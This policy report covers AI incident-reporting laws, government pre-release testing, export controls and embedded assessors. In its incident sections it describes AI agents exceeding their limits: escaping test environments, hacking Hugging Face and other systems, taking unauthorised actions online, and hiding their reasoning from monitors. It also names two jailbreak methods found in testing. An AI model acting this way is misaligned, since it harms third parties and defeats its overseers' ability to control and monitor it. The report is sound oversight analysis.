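Legislators who create a reporting duty must decide who reports, what triggers a report, what it must contain, who receives it and how officials check it. One badly drafted part can make the others useless. For example, a law might require every large developer to report model thefts in detail to an expert agency with its own inspectors. But if the law counts only thefts that lead to a death or injury, as California's does, the agency may never receive a report.

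### The federal rule of 2023

President Biden created the first American reporting requirement of this kind in October 2023, in Executive Order 14110. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President collect information from companies about industries that matter to national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they were training, or planned to train, a model powerful enough to threaten national security. They also had to report how they protected it from theft, who held its parameters and how it performed in safety tests.

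The order set temporary thresholds for these reports:

- 10²⁶ operations of training compute for AI models in general
- 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA
- 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster, whose owner had to report its location and total power

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one because biological models are much smaller than chatbots but might still help someone design a dangerous organism. ESM3, an American model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train in 2024, ten times the threshold. No publicly known general model had reached the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order.

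In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter whether they expected to cross a threshold within six months. Commerce would then send them questions, and they would have 30 days to answer. The proposal kept the general threshold but not the separate biological one. Commerce expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies and estimated that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

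President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Commerce never finished the rule. The White House had said a year earlier that Commerce was already compelling leading developers to report, but the government does not appear to have published anything they submitted. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials learned anything useful in the fifteen months the order lasted.

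### California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it close to California's law. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out the details for companies that sign it.

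| Law | Who is covered | What triggers a report | What the company reports | Who receives it | How officials check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | A critical safety incident, a new release or, for large developers, a regular date | A short account of the incident, a public report on the model, or a summary of risks from internal use | The state Office of Emergency Services and the public | No routine checks, but the attorney general can sue |
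| RAISE | The same, for models developed or used in New York | The same, plus registration for large developers | The same, plus details that identify the developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the public | No routine checks, but the attorney general can sue |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Crossing the threshold, a release, a serious incident or an official request | Notice of the model, technical documentation and incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office and, for some incidents, national authorities | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |

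The deadlines differ by jurisdiction. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has the same 24-hour rule, but its ordinary deadline is 72 hours. Under the EU code, a company has 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

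A California incident report can be brief. The section of the law reproduced by the legal database CounselStack requires a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require activity logs or test results.

Large developers in both states must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, which the laws define as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to a California Assembly analysis (2025), SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company must explain whether and how it assesses the risks, but it decides for itself what counts as a good assessment.

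The EU requires more technical detail. A provider must keep documents on how it trained and tested a model, including training compute and energy use, and hand them over on request. It must also publish a summary of its training data. A provider that learns a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training is still under way.

The state fines are small for companies of this size, and much smaller than those the Commission can impose. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The bill New York's legislature originally passed set the limits ten times higher. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

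### What the laws have produced so far

California's SB 53 is the only one of the state laws already in force, and the public has seen almost none of its results. Cal OES, the emergency services office, runs an online portal for incident reports and summaries of internal use but does not disclose how many it has received. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office's first annual summary, due in 2027, will omit the companies' names. There appears to be no record of a penalty under SB 53, or of how many incident reports the EU's AI Office has received.

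New York is still preparing. Its oversight office announced its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

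SB 53's first big test came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody was hurt, and California officials said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, companies must report the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, only if someone dies or is injured. They must also report incidents that cause catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of such harm.

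OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or testing. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company's proposed trigger is conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably Anthropic's incidents. It might not cover the September incident in which an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot, although the company thought it serious enough to halt its most advanced training.

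With a wider trigger, officials would not always have learned of incidents sooner. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, so even New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen after the public knew. Anthropic took six days to disclose its first three incidents publicly, so the same deadline would have given officials at least three days' notice. Its fourth incident went unnoticed for seven months, and a deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened that delay.

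California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has relied on older laws instead. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that he opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. On 16 November he sued the company under unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

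These are allegations, and the 80 events may range from minor escapes to serious attacks. Even so, OpenAI has described far fewer incidents in detail. Bonta got the number by investigating an attack that was already famous, and would have had much less reason to question a company that had kept its incidents quiet.

Governor Gavin Newsom's administration wants to widen SB 53's incident reporting, require companies to undergo independent testing, and let the state shut down dangerous models in an emergency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out these recommendations, which are not yet law.

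### Systems the regulator has never heard of

A regulator has to know that a system exists before asking about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) makes this point after comparing SB 53, RAISE, the EU rules and a proposed federal law. Officials can learn about a released model from customers, journalists and rivals, but they may have none of these sources for a model that only the company's staff use.

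A federal bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model parameters, but officials would need to know which company to ask. The bill's ban on deploying models that break its rules applies only to models made available outside the company, so a developer could use one internally for years without officials finding out.

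Kwon and Casper identify two further gaps. The first is unclear scope. SB 53 and RAISE require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word, so a company could describe months of daily use as research. In the EU, the detailed reports on a model are due when a company places it on the market. Kwon and Casper think most models in serious internal use would legally count as on the market, but nobody has tested this reading.

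The second is that an internal model can change faster than the reports on it. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February retraining it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. If each change looks minor, the company may decide that none needs reporting, even though by March the model can do much more than it could in January. SB 53 requires a summary of internal risks every three months, but a developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by telling the state in writing.

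New York requires large developers to register and to renew their registration every two years, so officials will know which companies to question but not which models those companies have. The revoked 2023 order was better in this respect because it required companies to give notice of a training run whether or not they planned to release the model.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A start-up with billions from investors but no revenue could train a frontier model and use it only for its own research. Under SB 53, it would have to report a critical safety incident but would not have to send the state any summaries of internal use. Stix and colleagues worry that such a company could gain great power from a model it never releases.

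Kwon and Casper analyzed the texts of the laws before companies had filed much under any of them, so their work shows what a company could avoid telling officials, not what companies are hiding. The timeline of events in 2026 still supports the general argument because, as far as the record shows, neither California's officials nor the public knew that OpenAI's internal research model existed until OpenAI disclosed the attack.

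### What a useful report would contain

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions that companies could answer in public reports or in confidential ones under the existing laws. They put the questions in four groups:

- **Capabilities:** how an internal model differs from the public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research skills, and what share of the company's internal computing it uses.
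- **Usage:** what tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training of frontier models a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the model, and whether staff have tried to make it fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what staff will do if the model behaves badly.

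The proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code, even if customers can also use it. This is sensible because a public model with permission to change its successor's training can be riskier than a secret model that only answers questions.

Several of the answers would be numbers, so an official could compare them over time and between companies. If a developer said that experts reviewed 90 percent of training changes in March and 30 percent in September, the official would know to ask why. The percentages could still mislead, because an engineer who approved 500 changes in an afternoon would count as having reviewed them all. An official would also need to know how much time reviewers spent and how often they rejected a change.

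Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies provide updates after each major change to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The public would see summaries, while regulators and trusted outside experts would receive sensitive details such as computing budgets. Companies already publish some of this information. Anthropic, for instance, said its staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model. But companies that volunteer favorable figures may resist a requirement to publish less favorable ones.

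### Reports from employees

Employees can tell officials what a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. From 2027, the attorney general will publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

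The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who maintains servers and notices agents sending each other messages might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but a dangerous test may not break any law.

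RAISE has no whistleblower protections of its own. The EU's general whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has an anonymous reporting channel.

Contracts can also discourage employees from speaking out. In 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their shares in it. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. Whistleblowers then complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

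Better whistleblower protection would probably not have revealed OpenAI's problem in May 2026, because the company did not yet understand what its agents were doing. A whistleblower law works best when someone understands a danger that managers refuse to act on, and it helps less when the relevant facts are spread across different teams.

### Reports to investors

Securities law gives governments another source of information. Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their finances and main risks in regular filings, and a company preparing to list its shares must disclose similar information in a prospectus. Investors can sue over misleading statements about "material" facts, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

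A 2023 SEC rule gives a listed company four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material. The rule concerns harm to the company's own systems and data. If a listed developer's agents attacked someone else's systems, the rule might not apply, but the company could still have to mention lawsuits or lost customers in its other filings.

These filings have two advantages over reports under SB 53. Anyone can read them, and executives who lie in them face much greater penalties. But they are written for investors, so a model that could help someone build a virus might not appear in them if the company expected no effect on its business. A start-up that raises money privately files almost nothing. An official could use the filings to check a developer's spending on chips against what it reports about training, but not to learn what its models can do.

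### Are the reports worth the trouble?

Companies' first complaint is the burden of reporting. A developer may soon have to describe the same incident to California, New York and the EU, on different forms and by different deadlines, and a similar Illinois law starts in 2027. The work is still modest for companies this large. If 15 companies had shared Commerce's estimated 5,000 hours equally, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one person's time. AEI is a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes so quickly.

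Duplicate reporting is a fairer complaint, and SB 53 partly addresses it. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the state can accept a report filed under a federal standard in place of a state report. No such standard exists yet.

Reporting may burden the officials who receive the reports more than the companies that send them. If California had required a report on each of the more than 80 events that Bonta describes, one developer alone would have sent one every few days during a busy period. Someone has to read the reports and decide which matter, and an office with a handful of staff could miss a serious warning, much as OpenAI missed its own.

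Leaks are a harder problem. A four-line incident report contains little that a thief or rival could use, but full answers to Charnock and colleagues' questions could reveal when a company started a major training run and how it protects its models. Both states keep the reports out of public records, and companies can have trade secrets redacted even from what legislators see, according to CalMatters (2025). But both states also let officials share reports with other agencies, which creates more copies that could be stolen or leaked.

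*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using a secure platform that financial regulators already have. That would be safer than email, but storing every developer's secrets in one place would also attract highly skilled hackers. Officials could reduce this risk by leaving the most sensitive records with the company and inspecting them there.

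The thresholds are the weakest part of the laws. DeepSeek's V3, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the estimate in the previous section. That is a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. The state laws have no lower threshold for biology, so a model like ESM3 falls below their general threshold by a factor of about a hundred.

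Supporters reply that a threshold is only a first filter, and that a simple number lets companies know in advance whether the law applies to them. The EU has the better design because the Commission can change its threshold without a new law and can designate a model that falls below it. California's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

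Critics also doubt that companies will report honestly on themselves. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 punishes false and misleading statements, which should deter lies, but it does less about honest mistakes, such as those in Anthropic's first account of its incidents.

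The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a detailed guide to putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law as a way to gather evidence before legislators write stricter rules. On this view, even a biased report is useful because it commits the company to an account that someone can later check. That is a good argument for starting with reports, provided someone checks them. California's legislators removed mandatory independent audits from SB 53 before passing it. In 2026 they created a system for approving independent verifiers, and Newsom's administration now wants to make their use compulsory.

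## Testing models before release and placing assessors inside companies

Officials who read a company's report learn only what its staff noticed and decided to write down. They can check the report by testing the model themselves. Five large American developers now let a small US government office do this before release, but no law requires it, and the office cannot block a release. The government nevertheless forced two models off the market in June 2026 with export controls. EU officials gained clear legal powers over AI models in August, and in the autumn two leading developers agreed to let independent assessors work inside their companies.

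### What happens in a government test

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, first agrees with a developer on which model to test and how to access it. The model usually stays on the company's servers, so testers can give it tasks remotely but cannot copy its parameters. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where officials can use secret material in their questions.

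Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with weaker safeguards or none. Testers use it to measure what the model can do, because a model that refuses to write a cyberattack may still be able to write one. They use the version meant for customers to find out how easily an attacker could bypass its safeguards.

The tests focus on national security risks from hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI agents that people might struggle to control. Other agencies supply knowledge that CAISI lacks. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Energy Department's nuclear security agency checks Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

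In December 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release. The American testers gave it 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45 percent, while the best earlier model they tried solved 35 percent. Officials learned from this that models were getting better at hacking, but the testers warned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

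When testing time is limited, testers may miss an attack that a model completes only occasionally. If a model's true chance of completing an attack is p, its chance of failing n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it fails all 10 attempts in a test, testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that p is below about 26 percent. After 100 straight failures, that limit falls to about 3 percent. Long simulated attacks are slow and expensive to repeat, so a short test can rule out reliable success but not occasional success.

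CAISI gives feedback to the developer. It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who may take part in the tests. The company makes the final decision on whether to release the model. CAISI has not announced a standard length for the tests, and the public sees the results only if CAISI or the company publishes them.

Some tests have made products safer. CAISI found that people could get past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI said CAISI had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Government staff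 can therefore catch dangers that developers miss, though the public knows about these cases because the companies chose to describe them.

### An office with little money and no law behind it

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some of models that were still unreleased.

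Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* points out that a company can withdraw from its agreement at any time and that CAISI cannot issue a subpoena or delay a release.

The office is also short of money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The Next Web puts CAISI's staff at "fewer than two hundred". With 200 people, the budget would come to $50,000 each, too little for an engineer's salary, let alone computing. CAISI must therefore have far fewer people or depend heavily on staff and equipment that others pay for.

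CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026, the White House pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, is now also its acting director. The administration has changed the center's name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

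The White House is also taking closer control. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some observers told ABC News that the change could bring CAISI more influence and money, while critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry.

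Nobody has produced evidence that officials have altered a finding. But CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Without published results, outsiders have little chance of noticing an altered finding.

### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

Government interest in testing grew after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

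White House staff then drafted an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed a version with 30 days.

Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models count as "covered frontier models" on the basis of classified hacking tests. The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

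The definition leaves out models that are dangerous in other ways. A model that could help someone design a virus but was poor at hacking might never be covered, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. A major developer might decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find a serious risk. Storing details of many companies' models in federal systems would also give hackers an attractive target.

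On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger tool when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Such a letter tells an individual company that it needs a licence for exports that the general rules may not restrict. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export.

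Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets Commerce control emerging technologies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. He warned in his letter that Chinese and Russian military intelligence might exploit the models, according to a Reuters account cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

The letter restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It probably had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Commerce later allowed release to specific trusted partners. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)), and Anthropic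 restored both models the next day.

The government did not publish the original letter when it sent it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted. There appears to be no public account of whether CAISI's tests prompted the letter or what changed in those 18 days. Other developers therefore could not learn from the case what would make their own models acceptable.

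Officials finished the framework for carrying out the June order by the deadline of 1 August but refused to release it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September. That month, the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project reached an agreement with the government after suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents in early November despite the agreement.

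### The argument that this is licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer knows that the government can take a model off the market within a day. It also knows that officials want to see its next model early. Refusing is legal but risky, so the developer has a strong reason to wait for approval. OpenAI, for example, initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

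Officials have also left it unclear in other cases whether they were making a request or giving an order. In October, Trump's AI task force told developers that they had to report security incidents, but named no penalty for not reporting them (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A week later, three federal agencies published practices for handling such incidents and called them voluntary (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

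The administration denies that it has created a licensing system and calls the framework voluntary. Section 3(c) of the June order rules out reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models. No public evidence shows that officials have forced another model off the market since June.

Both sides can be right about the law, because Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under that part of the order, and Lutnick used an export law that the order left untouched. But as long as he or a successor can send another letter, the voluntary framework is backed by a threat, so Conner is largely right about how the system works in practice.

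But an ordinary licensing system would protect developers better. An applicant for a pilot's licence can read the standard, expect a decision with reasons and appeal it. AI developers outside the small group that has seen the framework cannot read the rules. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) similarly objects that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking.

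Secret rules also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objects that the public cannot judge whether the tests are any good.

The government has sound reasons to classify the test questions, since a developer could train its model to pass them and a foreign government could learn from them what worries American officials. Those reasons don't justify hiding the deadlines, the list of people who see a model, or how a company can dispute a decision.

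### The British institute and the European Commission

The British government and the EU have divided expertise and legal power differently.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand a model | None | None | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Timing of tests | Before or after release, by agreement | Before or after release, by agreement | Mainly after a model reaches the EU market |
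| Published results | None since the summer | Regular reports on selected models | Apparently none yet |
| Penalty for refusing | None of its own | None | A fine, and possibly restrictions on sales |

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the British government's science and technology department and has roughly $80 million a year, if ABC News' comparison is right. Its staff caught Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions online during a test, and the institute has kept publishing while CAISI has gone quiet. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that recent models can solve harder problems without showing their reasoning and have more control over the reasoning they do show. This makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence for testers who use it to help judge a model.

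The institute depends on the goodwill of American companies and, increasingly, the American government. Lutnick's June letter covered foreign people everywhere, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let British testers use its models. Conner asks whether the secret US framework also prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. British ministers could pass a law giving the institute a right of access, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

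The European Commission has legal powers that the other two lack. Under the EU's AI Act, it can ask a developer for documents. If these don't show whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access to the model, including its source code if necessary. The Commission can also order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

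The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. EU companies can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice, whereas Anthropic had no comparable protection in June.

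The first serious use of these powers may be close. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contained and tested their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026).

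Some lawyers think the Commission may lack jurisdiction. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI could make this argument about the Hugging Face attack, because an internal research model drove most of it. The Commission could answer that another part of the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks from a model's "development" as well as its use.

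If the lawyers are right, the Commission will be able to test and recall products but will have little power over models that companies use only internally. European officials would then face much the same gap in authority as American officials, despite their stronger law.

### Assessors who work inside the company

A test examines a model over a few days or weeks. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access to a company, who can watch how staff use a model and return when something changes.

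Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced such access for six staff of METR, the nonprofit that had studied the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners, the government inspectors who work full time inside the largest American banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other groups: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for examining how AI systems behave; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings.

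| | METR at Anthropic | Four groups at OpenAI | Resident bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreements | Federal law |
| Access | Like an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each group | The bank's records and staff |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for delays | Reports stay confidential |
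| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Rarely an issue, since reports stay secret |
| Power to force changes | None | None | Their agency can issue orders, fine the bank and remove executives |

Bank examiners can see almost everything at a bank and disclose almost none of it to the public, but they do not need publicity because their agency can act on what they find. METR's only leverage is publicity. If its staff found a serious danger at Anthropic, they could warn managers and later publish a report, but they could not order anyone to stop a training run. The announced terms also do not appear to require assessors to tell the government, so officials may learn of a problem only when the public does.

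The right to publish therefore matters more to AI assessors than to bank examiners, and much depends on the redaction terms. Anthropic has promised to keep redactions narrow. OpenAI's category of confidential information could be broad, because almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential. A delay could also make a warning useless if the company had trained its next model in the meantime. Both companies could reduce these doubts by letting assessors disclose how much text the company removed and whether the assessors objected.

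Six people cannot follow everything at a company whose search for incidents covered about 481 million records. METR's staff would have to rely on software, including AI models, to decide which records to read. They could still help by attending meetings, questioning engineers and checking whether managers acted on warnings. Someone with that job at OpenAI might have recognised the warning signs that the company missed before the Hugging Face attack.

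The assessors' independence is harder to judge. They depend on the company's permission to stay, and they come from the same small group of experts that AI companies hire from. Senior US bank examiners generally have to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised. Neither AI company's announced terms appear to include a similar rule. Goodfire has an unusual conflict of interest because Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in it in 2025. METR has staff or access at both companies, so it can compare their practices, but it must keep each one's secrets from the other.

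OpenAI's choice of Transluce is more reassuring. Earlier in the year, Transluce had used public data to trace apparent OpenAI activity on US government websites, so OpenAI was probably not looking only for friendly assessors.

Banking also shows that supervisors can fail even with close access and legal power. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had found some of the bank's weaknesses but had failed to make it fix them quickly enough. AI assessors have less power than those supervisors did, so companies could ignore their warnings.

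### Warnings from the National Security Agency

So far, information has mostly flowed from companies to officials. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wants officials to share more with companies. Section 701 of its 2027 bill, S. 4615, would set up a three-year pilot in which the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would share intelligence and threat information with frontier developers.

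If the NSA learned that Chinese hackers planned to steal a model by breaking into one of its developer's software suppliers, the agency might hesitate to pass on the warning for fear of exposing its source. Under the pilot, it would have a regular channel and known contacts, and it could send the technical details the developer needed without revealing how it got them. CSET argued for this kind of sharing but accepted that some intelligence would remain too sensitive to share.

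The pilot would help protect models but reveal little about what developers had built. The NSA would gain no right to inspect a laboratory or demand test results, though it might learn something from developers' questions and replies. Under section 704 of the bill, the same NSA centre would also give companies and academics a place to do AI security research, including tests of models before release.

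Congress should consider how many jobs it wants the NSA to do. The agency already decides which models the June order covers. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and The Next Web reported in May that it was using Mythos. An agency that benefits from a model's hacking skill may not be the best judge of whether others should have the model. It might also prefer to keep quiet about a software flaw that a model has found so that it can exploit the flaw. CAISI has no such interest, which is a good reason to keep it involved in testing even though the NSA knows more about cyberattacks.

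Section 701 will become law this year only if it survives in the defence bill.

### When a company refuses

CAISI, the British institute and the embedded assessors share a basic weakness, which is that a company can refuse to work with them. Refusing would hurt its reputation somewhat and might lose it government business, but none of these bodies could penalise it.

American companies have seen the government punish defiance in other ways. In March 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company ruled out the use of its models in autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. A federal judge later called the label "Orwellian", according to SecureWorld. The dispute was not about testing, but it gives every developer a reason to stay on good terms with officials. Cooperation given for that reason is hard to rely on, because it may depend on who is in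 office and which companies they like.

Several people want Congress to replace this pressure with a law. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order created a workable structure but should have made it mandatory. OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for mandatory testing that month but disagreed about what should happen when a model fails.

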